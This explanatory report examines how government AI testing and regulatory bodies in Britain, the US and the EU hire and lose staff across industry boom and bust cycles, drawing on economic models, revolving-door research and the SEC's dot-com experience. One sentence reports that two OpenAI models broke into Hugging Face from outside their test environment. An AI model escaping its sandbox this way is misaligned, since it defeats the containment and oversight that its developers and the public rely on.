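# Staffing government AI evaluators and regulators through boom and bust cycles

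## Who tests and regulates AI for governments, and why hiring follows the market

Government AI evaluators and regulators are the public employees who test advanced AI systems and enforce rules on the companies that build them. Most of these jobs are only a few years old. Britain and the United States set up their testing bodies in 2023, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and AI agents) only since August 2026. These bodies all compete for staff with AI companies, which usually pay more. A government's ability to fill these jobs therefore depends on the state of the industry and on how much money and attention politicians give AI oversight.

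These bodies have existed only during an AI boom. Predictions of how a slump would affect them have to draw on the experience of bank supervisors, securities regulators and government technology teams, which have been through earlier cycles.

### Testing models and enforcing rules

An AI evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour. The evaluator starts with a question an official needs answered, such as whether a model would give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and turns it into tasks a model can attempt, with a rule for scoring them. The evaluator then runs the model on those tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated what this work would cost the US government, points out that results increasingly depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task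 in many steps. An evaluator who tries only one set-up may badly underestimate the model. Judging the results is also slow, because someone has to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

Government testing often produces a measured comparison. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on cyber tasks. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

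Staffing needs depend heavily on how long a finished test stays useful. IFP expects test suites to run for many years before they need major updates, so a government could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to running the tests. If so, a body could lose some of its test designers and carry on for a while. That looks optimistic for at least part of the field, because IFP also calls building tests for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and for resistance to deliberate attack an open research problem. A body that works on open research problems needs its researchers every year.

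Regulation starts from a legal duty rather than a technical question. A regulator asks a company for documents, compares them with what the law requires, investigates where something looks wrong, and can order changes or impose a fine. The EU sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of models with "systemic risk", a category that carries additional duties under the EU's AI Act, received additional questions. The EU also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and staff have to read the files that each of these brings in.

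Testing and regulation overlap when an enforcement case depends on what a model can do. The decision may then rest on a test result, and the company's own experts will look for flaws in it.

### The bodies in London, Washington and Brussels

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

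Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its official description now uses a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most writing about the centre uses CAISI. It uses voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards, and evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

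The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with powers of compulsion. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces these powers to Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluation), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines). The fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

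AI testing in the United States is officially voluntary, but the government evidently has a lot of influence over companies even without a statute. Executive Order 14409 on AI and security, which President Trump signed in June 2026, expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to the law firm summary Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The White House then finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

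Because of these legal differences, losing staff would affect the AI Office and AISI differently. If the AI Office lost its best technical people, it would still have the right to demand a model but would be less able to do anything useful with it. AISI has no such right. Competent testing is part of what it can offer a company, so a weaker staff could in time reduce its access as well. (The 17-day interruption was political and had nothing to do with AISI's competence.) Legal powers also do not guarantee that a regulator finds out about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

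### Which skills AI companies also buy

Governments and AI companies both want machine-learning engineers and researchers most. These people build the tests, write the scaffolding and get the models to run. Some specialise in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), in control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do) or in attacks on a model's safeguards. AI companies employ people for all of this work, and IFP remarks that industry already excels at testing general capabilities. AISI's technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IFP also concluded that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers above the top of the ordinary civil service scale to compete. Security specialists are also in demand from both governments and AI companies, but banks, defence contractors and software firms want them too, so their pay depends less on how well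 the AI industry is doing.

The AI market has less effect on the supply of experts in biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons. AI companies hire some of them, but governments have long employed them for other reasons, and IFP expects CAISI to develop tests in these fields with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. An evaluator on loan from a nuclear laboratory will not leave in an AI boom or start looking for work in an AI slump.

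The AI Office also employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the AI Act itself creates private demand for them. Providers have to draft documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign a code of practice or show that they comply in some other way. People who know how the regulator works are best placed to help with this. Stricter enforcement can therefore make the staff who carry it out more valuable to outside employers, which is one source of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees.

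Governments cannot buy everything this work requires. NIST (2026) describes testing agreements under which developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and tests can take place in classified environments. An excellent engineer recruited from a company may still need a security clearance and some months to learn how to write up results so that officials can act on them. A slump might lead more engineers to apply, but it would not supply people who already know how to do this work inside a government.

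### Two cycles and their four combinations

The labour-market cycle is the rise and fall in private demand and pay for a given skill. The budget cycle is the rise and fall in the public money and political attention that an oversight body receives. A government can underfund its evaluators even when the AI industry is at its peak, though people often assume that a boom in AI brings a boom in AI oversight. The table shows what we would expect in each case, based on ordinary reasoning about pay and vacancies.

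| | Generous public money | Tight public money |
|---|---|---|
| Industry boom | The body can open posts and, where pay rules allow, improve its offers. Candidates still compare those offers with company pay, and experienced staff keep hearing from recruiters. | The body has few posts to fill and cannot match outside offers. Staff leave faster than it replaces them. |
| Industry slump | Experienced people apply who would not have applied before. Existing staff have fewer reasons to go. | Good candidates apply and find no vacancies. Few staff resign, but the body loses people through cuts, hiring freezes and term appointments (jobs with a fixed end date) that nobody renews. |

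CAISI in late 2026 looks like the top right-hand cell. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports departures, no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has. The market is not to blame for all of this. The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months, but neither event is much evidence about salaries. AISI has drawn top technical talent into government while paying less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Pay matters, but people also take these jobs for the mission, the access to models and the colleagues.

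Political attention also shifts faster than budgets. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models, the White House set up a task force within days, by IFP's account, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. The President's budget request for the following fiscal year predated both models. A government body can therefore have to respond to sudden attention with last year's budget, and any extra money may arrive a year or two later, after the attention has gone.

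### The boom in late 2026 and the case for taking a slump seriously

Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI. The Bank of England estimates that the biggest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the previous year's amount and around 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure combines their existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it covers what they have promised to pay or might have to pay, not money already lost.

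In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". (Circular financing usually means that suppliers fund the customers who then buy from them.) The committee worries that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread to others. It also noted that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly, and that it was unclear how much of the investment would ever turn into earnings. 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*, a Hong Kong press account of the Bank's findings, reports that share prices had already fallen sharply on such doubts, though on some measures they still looked high.

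The boom may well continue for years. The same committee judged that AI investment has supported global growth, that spillovers between markets have been limited and that the UK financial system has been resilient. But an industry that spends borrowed money in expectation of future profits can cut back quickly if lenders lose confidence, and hiring is among the easier things to cut. Where companies pay staff partly in shares, a fall in the share price also narrows the gap between company and government pay offers.

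The Bank's committee also finds that government debt is rising around the world relative to the size of economies, which it says reduces governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. If AI investment has been supporting growth, a collapse in it would probably reduce tax revenue just as skilled people became available. That would put oversight bodies in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, with good applicants and no vacancies. A serious AI incident during the slump could instead lead governments to spend more on oversight.

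### How far other industries can serve as a guide

The best evidence on how cycles affect public oversight comes from finance and government IT, but it applies imperfectly to AI. Financial regulators have drawn on a large profession with established careers, and some have pay rules and sources of income that no AI body has. AI evaluation is a small field. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a unit that small, a turnover rate (the share of staff who leave in a year) that would barely affect a large agency could remove the only people who understand a particular test.

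A slump in AI shares also might not reduce demand for the skills governments most want. Companies under pressure could stop building data centres and lay off sales staff while still competing hard to hire the few hundred people who can find a dangerous flaw in a model. Or they could cut safety testing to save money. Experience with bank examiners or web developers cannot show which is more likely.

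A fall in share prices also does not have to mean slower technical progress or less need for oversight. The Bank found that frontier AI capabilities, notably in AI agents and open-weight models, continued to grow between July and November 2026, while investors' expectations were swinging. Those months were not a slump, and a long shortage of capital could well slow the training of new models, but existing models would remain in use. An open-weight model stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it, whatever happens to the company that released it, and AISI's measurements put the best of these models only months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A banking bust tends to reduce the new lending that supervisors have to examine, but an AI bust might leave evaluators with just as many capable models to test and developers with less money to spend on making them safe.

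## Why regulators lose skilled staff when industry booms

When companies raise pay during a boom, some regulatory staff leave for better-paid jobs. An economic model of banking offers an explanation of why the most able people would leave first and why even a modest number of resignations would do a lot of damage. Career records of US bank regulators allow a partial check on the model. They confirm that staff leave in booms, but give less support to the idea that booms draw away the best people in particular.

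### A model of bankers and regulators

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models workers of two skill levels who can become either bankers or regulators. In both jobs, a high-skill worker succeeds at a task with probability q<sub>H</sub> and a low-skill worker with a lower probability, q<sub>L</sub>. A bank gives each worker one project to oversee, which earns the bank a profit p if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Because banks compete for staff, a worker's average pay equals the average profit they bring in, which is q<sub>H</sub> × p for a high-skill worker and q<sub>L</sub> × p for a low-skill worker.

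A regulator investigates a banker to find out whether the banker has misbehaved. Regulatory agencies have a fixed budget and want as many successful investigations as it will buy. Besides pay, their staff get what Bond and Glode call an intrinsic benefit, which could be a sense of public service, a taste for power or useful training. Bankers get the chance to profit from misconduct, and the value of that chance depends on r, the probability that a regulator effectively investigates a given banker. Bond and Glode assume that the intrinsic benefit is worth more than the chance to misbehave, so an agency can pay less than a bank, and the discount is the same for everybody.

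That flat discount produces Bond and Glode's main result, that "the job that people intrinsically enjoy more ends up with worse workers". In their example the success probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, p is 300, and public work has a net advantage worth 50. Banks pay high-skill workers 200 and low-skill workers 100, so an agency can attract them for 150 and 50. The high-skill worker is twice as productive but costs the agency three times as much, so a successful investigation costs 225 with a high-skill worker and 150 with a low-skill one. An agency that wants the most for its money therefore hires high-skill workers only when it has run out of low-skill ones.

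A boom is a rise in p. Bond and Glode's example does not include one, but its effect follows from their equations. Suppose there are 100 low-skill and 200 high-skill workers, each regulator can investigate one banker, and the agencies have 10,500 to spend. Competition between agencies pushes up the pay of low-skill regulators until an investigation costs the same whoever does it.

| | Before the boom | After bank profits rise by 20% |
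|---|---|---|
| Profit from a successful project (p) | 300 | 360 |
| Pay of a high-skill regulator | 150 | 190 |
| Pay of a low-skill regulator | 75 | 95 |
| High-skill regulators | 20 | about 5 |
| Low-skill regulators | 100 | 100 |
| Bankers | 180 | about 195 |
| Successful investigations | about 47 | about 37 |
| Chance of an effective investigation (r) | 26% | 19% |

The low-skill regulators stay because the agency was already paying them more than it needed to. Before the boom they earned 75, when 50 would have been enough to keep them. The high-skill regulators were paid only just enough to make them willing to work for the agency, so they leave as soon as banks offer more and the agency cannot match it.

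The number of regulators falls by only 12% in this example, but r falls by more than a quarter, because the people who left have become bankers who need supervision and the average regulator is less able. The real drop would be a little larger, because the table holds the net advantage of public work at 50. Weaker enforcement makes misconduct more profitable, which makes banking more attractive and forces agencies to raise their offers again.

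This feedback can lead to more than one stable outcome. Two countries with similar banks and regulatory budgets could end up with very different amounts of misconduct, and a small change in profits or budgets could move a country from one outcome to the other. In the model, a budget cut has the same effects as a boom, so an oversight body that faces an industry boom and tight public money at once, as CAISI apparently does, is under pressure from both.

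### Why the model treats this as efficient

Bond and Glode also prove that this allocation of workers is efficient for a given regulatory budget, meaning that moving workers between the two jobs can't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The agencies already employ the people who deliver investigations most cheaply, so replacing them with abler staff would mean fewer investigations for the same money. The only other option is to move people from regulation into banking, but banks have already hired everyone they can employ at a profit, and any extra misconduct would make a larger banking sector even less worthwhile.

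The proof's assumptions limit this claim. The proof takes the budget as fixed, so the allocation counts as efficient even if the government spends far too little on regulation. It also assumes that banks capture the whole value of the good investments they make. The intrinsic benefit must exceed the gain from misconduct, or the ablest workers become regulators and the proof fails. Finally, two mediocre investigators must be able to do the work of one good one. Bond and Glode concede that their results depend on some substitution of this kind.

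More money alone would therefore not close the skill gap. A larger budget would pay for more supervision, but agencies would spend it on the less skilled people who are cheapest to hire away from banks. An agency also should not make its jobs less enjoyable to attract different applicants, because that enjoyment lets it pay less.

### What the careers of bank regulators show

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses 34,064 CVs from a professional networking site, all belonging to people who had at some point worked for a US bank regulator, such as the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) or a state banking department. It tracks who moved between the private sector and regulation, in either direction, in each year from 1988 to 2013.

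Net movement into regulation rose when the economy did badly, with a correlation of −0.6 with economic growth. Before 2007, this was mostly because fewer regulators left. Around a recession, moves out of regulation fell by about 1.35 percentage points a year, while moves in rose by only about 0.15 points. Booms hurt these agencies mainly by drawing away existing staff, and much less by discouraging new people from joining.

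Recruitment mattered more after 2007. Lucca and colleagues attribute this largely to the surge in demand for supervisors after the financial crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened US financial regulation. A political decision to hire probably contributed more to that surge than the slump itself did.

People also moved out of regulation more often in states and years where local banks were more profitable, even after the researchers allowed for recessions. Higher bank profitability is the closest thing in the data to a rise in Bond and Glode's p. Its link with departures weakens once the researchers account for bad loans and bank failures, but it suggests that a boom in one industry can draw staff out of its regulator without a general boom. Still, regulators' staff were not especially mobile. Moves into and out of regulation totaled about 9% of the sample a year, compared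 with job changes of about 20% a year in a group that had never worked for a regulator.

The agencies also seem to have become worse at keeping people. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed three years or more, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. Assuming a constant chance of leaving, about 4% of the earlier group left each year, compared with about 14% of the later one. At those rates, a unit of 36 people, the size of the EU's model evaluation team when enforcement began, would lose one or two people a year or about five. Both shares come from a fitted straight line, so they don't show how retention varied from year to year. The line falls by 1.2 percentage points a year, or by 0.9 points after adjusting for education and seniority, so some of the decline may reflect changes in whom the agencies employed.

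The findings on education fit poorly with Bond and Glode's model, which would lead us to expect the ablest people to react most to the cycle. People with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree stayed about two years less than their colleagues, a large gap when the median stay was six years, but they left sooner at all points in the cycle. Their moves did not respond to recessions significantly more or less than those of less educated staff. The estimated difference is close to zero, and precise enough to make a gap of more than about a third of the overall effect unlikely. This does not refute the model, because a degree is a crude measure of ability and the best examiner in an office may not have a doctorate. It suggests that agencies lose educated staff steadily, and that in a slump these staff leave more slowly but still sooner than their colleagues.

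The CVs have several weaknesses. Posting one is voluntary, and someone who expects to spend a whole career at the FDIC has less reason to do it than someone looking for a job at a bank. The sample therefore probably overstates how much people move. It also includes fewer people from earlier years, because older and retired people are less likely to have profiles. Where dates were missing, the researchers had to guess whether the gap was unemployment or an omission. About 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who never examine a bank.

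These problems affect some findings more than others. The results on the business cycle are fairly reliable, because the researchers compared each person's moves in different years and people have no obvious reason to forget a job because it began in a recession. The comparison group also changed jobs about as often as people in a large government survey. The long decline in length of stay is less reliable, because someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1989 may well leave it off a CV decades later, while a recent graduate lists every short job. That alone would make recent stays look shorter.

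### Favours or training

People who expect to leave a regulator might go easy on companies that could hire them, which economists call the "quid pro quo" view of the revolving door. On the "regulatory schooling" view, companies hire former regulators for their expertise, so ambitious staff have a reason to be thorough and to show it. A boom makes the staff who have not yet left more lenient if the quid pro quo view is right, but gives them a reason to work harder if the schooling view is right.

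Some of the best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, matched more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Applications are assigned more or less at random within a technical field, so examiners cannot pick the strong ones. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality, since patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations.

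This leniency was greater when private job growth was strong. Examiners' grant rate for future employers was 7.4 percentage points higher than otherwise in years of weak growth, and 16 points higher in years of strong growth. A boom can therefore affect the judgement of staff who are still in their posts, and counting resignations would not measure this effect. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this can happen without a deal, because an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone who might soon employ them.

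Senior US federal staff may not contact their old agency on business matters for a year after they leave, but the ban applies only above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that an unusual number of employees in 33 agencies earned just under that amount. About half of the staff in these agencies responded to the rule, giving up roughly $6,400 each to keep their future job options open. They tended to be strong performers, with more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, was exempt until 2013. Once the ban applied there, lawyers above the salary limit brought more enforcement actions, probably because they had less to gain from pleasing industry.

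*The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) found that 38% of US state insurance commissioners later worked in the insurance industry, and that they were more lenient about insurers' finances than other commissioners.

The evidence for training comes mostly from banking and securities. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers, 31% of whom left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government. For a typical increase in the new firm's specialisation, damages in the lawyer's earlier cases were 28% higher, and the lawyer was more likely to have charged the chief executive. They also found some signs of favours, for example among Washington-based lawyers who moved to these firms. The study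 covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who did a company a favour by never charging it.

Lucca and colleagues found that staff left bank regulators more often when and where enforcement was heavy. If staff got bank jobs by being lax, we would expect the opposite. They rightly call this a naive test, since it compares whole agencies and cannot show how any staff member treated a particular bank.

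Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites their finding that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had at least one director or senior executive from a financial regulator. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose that day by about 0.6% more than the industry's. The recruits also earned a salary premium. Investors could have been pricing in either expertise or influence. But in the following quarter the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm borrowed less. Shive and Forster found no such change when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it, and they found little sign of lower fines before or after a hire. These results suggest that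 the recruits brought expertise in managing risk, although the data cover only public enforcement, and bank supervisors do much of their work in private.

Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found that agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads with revolving-door careers. Agencies also issued more complex rules under these heads, which could make a former regulator's knowledge more valuable. However, agency heads are often political appointees, and their behavior is a poor guide to how junior examiners behave.

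These findings are compatible if the jobs differ. An SEC trial lawyer fights in public against opponents who can judge the work, so being tough is a way to show skill. A patent examiner makes many small decisions with little real review, and may later work for the firm on the other side. Officials are most likely to do favours when their decisions are hard to see and the beneficiary could hire them.

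A longer ban on industry jobs would also make it harder to recruit regulators. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), a shorter account by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, estimates that extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands lenient staff would halve leniency but reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1%. These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. Bond and Glode reach a similar conclusion from theory. In a later part of their paper, the intrinsic benefit of working as a regulator is training, and young regulators who become highly skilled move to banks in mid-career. If a government stops them from moving, it has to pay more to hire them.

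### How well the model fits AI evaluators

Bond and Glode wrote about banks, so applying their model to AI evaluators is open to argument. The basic mechanism transfers easily, because AI companies want many of the skills that evaluators have, the absolute pay gap is widest for the best people, and public budgets do not rise automatically when company pay does.

Many evaluators take the job partly because they worry about the risks of advanced AI, and the predictions of Bond and Glode's model depend on what kind of satisfaction this gives them. In the main version, people value being a regulator however well they do the job, which fits an evaluator who mainly likes belonging to a public body. Bond and Glode also consider regulators who value each useful result. Someone who succeeds twice as often then gets twice as much satisfaction, so the discount the agency gets on their pay grows with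 skill. If this were the only reward, and misconduct offered bankers nothing, skilled and unskilled investigators would cost the same per result, and an agency would have no reason to prefer cheaper people. An evaluator who mainly wants to find dangerous flaws is therefore a better prospect for a government than the main version implies. Most people probably want some of both, and in that case Bond and Glode's conclusion generally still holds.

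People concerned about AI risk do not have to work in government, though. In the model, only regulators receive the intrinsic benefit, but AI companies also have safety teams, and an evaluator may reasonably think that testing an AI system before release does more good from inside the company than from outside. The intrinsic benefit helps regulators keep staff only if it is greater in public work than in the best company job, and for some people the difference may be zero or negative. The difference could also change during a boom. If companies are growing because their AI systems are becoming more capable, some evaluators will worry more and become more drawn to public work, while others will conclude that the important decisions are now made inside companies.

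The efficiency result fits AI testing badly because it assumes that several less able investigators can replace an able one. That is plausible for checking loan files but much less so for finding a new way around a model's safeguards, because ten people who lack the skill to do it cannot replace one who has it. A government that hired evaluators by cost per completed test could get many routine results and miss an important flaw.

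The probability r also needs a different interpretation. In banking, it is the chance that a regulator effectively investigates a given banker, who then faces a penalty for any misconduct. That fits the EU AI Office reasonably well, since it can fine companies. AISI and CAISI cannot, so their nearest equivalent is the chance that testers find a serious problem in a given model. An evaluator who joins an AI company hardly adds to the testing workload, but a boom does, because it funds more models and more powerful agents.

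Both readings of the revolving door could apply to AI evaluators. Because there are only a few leading AI companies, evaluators know who their likely future employers are and often test those companies' models. In this respect they resemble patent examiners. But finding a serious flaw is also a very good way to show employers their skill, particularly if the result is published and other experts can check it. The risk of favours is greater in decisions that outsiders never see, such as whether to spend another week on a suspicious result or how strongly to word a private warning.

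## The US securities regulator through the dot-com boom and bust

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went through a complete boom-and-bust cycle between 1998 and 2006. It lost about a third of its staff while internet shares were booming and far fewer after the crash. After a run of accounting scandals, Congress gave it a very large budget increase, on top of new freedom to raise pay. Resignations fell by two-thirds between 2000 and 2003. Most of that fall came before the SEC had any power to raise its pay scale, and regulators that had set their own pay for years saw a similar fall, so better pay was probably not the main reason.

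Most of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its figures are for fiscal years, which run from October to September, so fiscal 2001 ended more than three months before the SEC's pay law.

### A third of the staff gone in three years

Over 1,000 people, including more than 500 attorneys, left the SEC from 1998 to 2000, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001). Turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners averaged 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate in comparable jobs across the government. The SEC had 280 vacancies in 2001, or about 250 by a later GAO count.

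The SEC kept hiring, and its permanent staff grew from 2,656 in 1998 to 2,806 in 2000, but it was replacing experienced staff with beginners. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) cites the SEC's estimate that a new employee needs about two years to become fully productive. The attorneys who left in 1999 had stayed for 2.5 years on average, down from 3.4 years in 1992. On those figures, a typical departing attorney had done about six months of fully productive work there. At the start of 2000, 76% of examiners had been at the SEC for less than three years.

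The boom also gave these less experienced staff more to do. Companies sent the SEC 59% more filings in 2000 than in 1991, while the staff time for reviewing them grew by 29%. The SEC fully reviewed every initial public offering, which left fewer people to read the reports of companies that were already public. In 2001 it fully reviewed the finances of about 16% of the companies that filed annual reports, short of its goal of 30% to 35%. Open enforcement cases rose by 77% between 1991 and 2000. SEC officials blamed this partly on turnover, because when someone left, their cases could wait until someone else took over. People in the industry also complained to GAO that inexperienced examiners worked slowly and sometimes focused on procedural violations instead of substantive ones.

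### Why staff said they left

For its 2001 report, GAO surveyed current and former SEC attorneys, accountants and examiners. It received responses from 1,380 current staff (a 72% response rate) and 336 former staff (69%). These are good rates, especially for former staff, whom employers often find hard to trace.

Pay was by far the most common reason for leaving. It was a somewhat or very important reason for 78% of former staff, and 70% of current staff rated it the same way as a reason they might leave. Among current staff, 79% of attorneys gave it this rating, compared with 56% of accountants and 59% of examiners. SEC officials told GAO that staff often earned 50% less than people in comparable private jobs, and 18% to 39% less than their counterparts at other federal financial regulators. Those regulators could set their own pay, while the SEC had to use the ordinary civil service scale.

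The second most common reason was a lack of opportunities for advancement, which 57% of former staff and 43% of current staff considered important. This was also partly a pay problem. An attorney could reach grade 14 of the civil service scale quite quickly and then get stuck, because almost 31% of the SEC's permanent jobs were at that grade and only 12% were at grade 15. Staff also complained about unpaid overtime and poor administrative support, communication and supervision, but a high percentage were satisfied with the job overall and with their work-life balance.

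These answers probably overstate the importance of pay a little. The SEC was asking Congress for a pay law at the time, so staff had an obvious reason to stress pay, and it is easier to complain about pay than to criticize a supervisor. But former employees, who had nothing to gain from a pay rise at the SEC, cited pay even more often.

Few SEC employees left for other financial regulators, although the pay gap with those agencies got a lot of attention in Washington. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) used government personnel records to track permanent staff at nine federal agencies. From 1998 to 2000, seven people moved from the SEC to another financial regulator, while 719 resigned from the federal government altogether. The records do not show where those 719 went next, but officials at the nine agencies named private companies as their main competitors. "Pay parity", the legal authority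 to match the pay of comparable regulators, could therefore help the SEC keep staff only by also narrowing the larger pay gap with private firms.

SEC officials accepted that people would always leave for higher salaries, but thought pay parity under the law might keep them for a year or two beyond their first two years.

### The pay law, the scandals and 842 new posts

Congress passed the pay law, the Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act, and the president signed it in January 2002. By then the internet boom was over and the energy company Enron had gone bankrupt amid an accounting scandal. The law allowed the SEC to pay more but did not provide the money. In February the SEC's chairman warned the Senate that leaving the law unfunded could make staff losses even worse than before, and one experienced attorney on a fellowship had already cited the delay as a reason for leaving. The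 SEC finally introduced its new pay scale in May 2002, using $24.8 million left over from the previous year.

The scandals led to the large budget increase. The SEC had first asked for $466 million for 2003. In July 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom also went bankrupt, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and authorised $776 million for the SEC. Congress eventually provided $716 million, 45% more than the SEC had spent the year before. The SEC decided to spend most of the increase on technology and 842 new posts, which would take its staff from 3,165 to 4,007.

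Filling these posts took much longer than creating them. Congress did not approve the money until February 2003, five months into the fiscal year, and the SEC ran on a stopgap budget until then. In July, Hillman told a congressional subcommittee that the SEC had filled only a few of the posts (*Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2003). GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004) reports that the SEC ended the year with $120 million unspent and 782 vacancies. It still had 454 vacancies in March 2004.

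Some of the delay was procedural, and Congress dealt with part of it in July 2003 by letting the SEC skip the usual competitive process when it hired accountants, economists and examiners. The SEC still could not hire enough accountants. Between September 2003 and March 2004, the division that reviews company accounts filled only 56 of its 193 vacancies and had to bring in a national recruiting firm, while the regional offices filled 210 of 294. SEC officials told GAO that companies were hiring accountants to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, and that the new audit regulator set up under the same law was also competing for them. Sarbanes-Oxley had therefore paid for the SEC's new posts but also made accountants more expensive to hire, even though the wider job market was weak.

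The SEC never quite reached its target. It had about 3,800 staff in August 2005, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), and its permanent staff fell by more than 200 the following year.

### What the 2004 survey could and could not measure

GAO surveyed a random sample of 531 SEC attorneys, accountants and examiners in March and April 2004, after the pay rise, and received 388 usable responses (*Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey*, 2004). Satisfaction with pay, flexible hours and working from home had risen significantly since 2001. But staff were less happy with their immediate supervisors, with how promptly managers passed on information and with guidance on priorities. They were also more dissatisfied with the appraisal system, which the SEC had replaced in 2003. They thought it did little to motivate people and that managers applied it inconsistently.

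The survey left out 648 people whom the SEC had hired in the previous three years, more than a quarter of the staff in these jobs. GAO did this to keep the two surveys comparable, but it made them less comparable in one important respect. The 2001 survey included newcomers and people who were about to leave. By 2004 many of the most dissatisfied had gone, and everyone in the sample had been at the SEC for at least about two and a half years. Average satisfaction with pay could therefore have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. The survey also missed everybody who had joined because of the new pay scale, and they were the best people to ask whether it had helped recruitment.

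The survey's negative findings are more reliable than its positive ones because it sampled people who had stayed. People who stay in a job for years usually like it more than those who leave, so the sample should make supervision look better than it is.

GAO also dropped its questions about future plans and reasons for leaving, so the survey shows that long-serving staff were happier with their pay in 2004 but not that they stayed because of better pay.

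### Better pay or fewer jobs elsewhere

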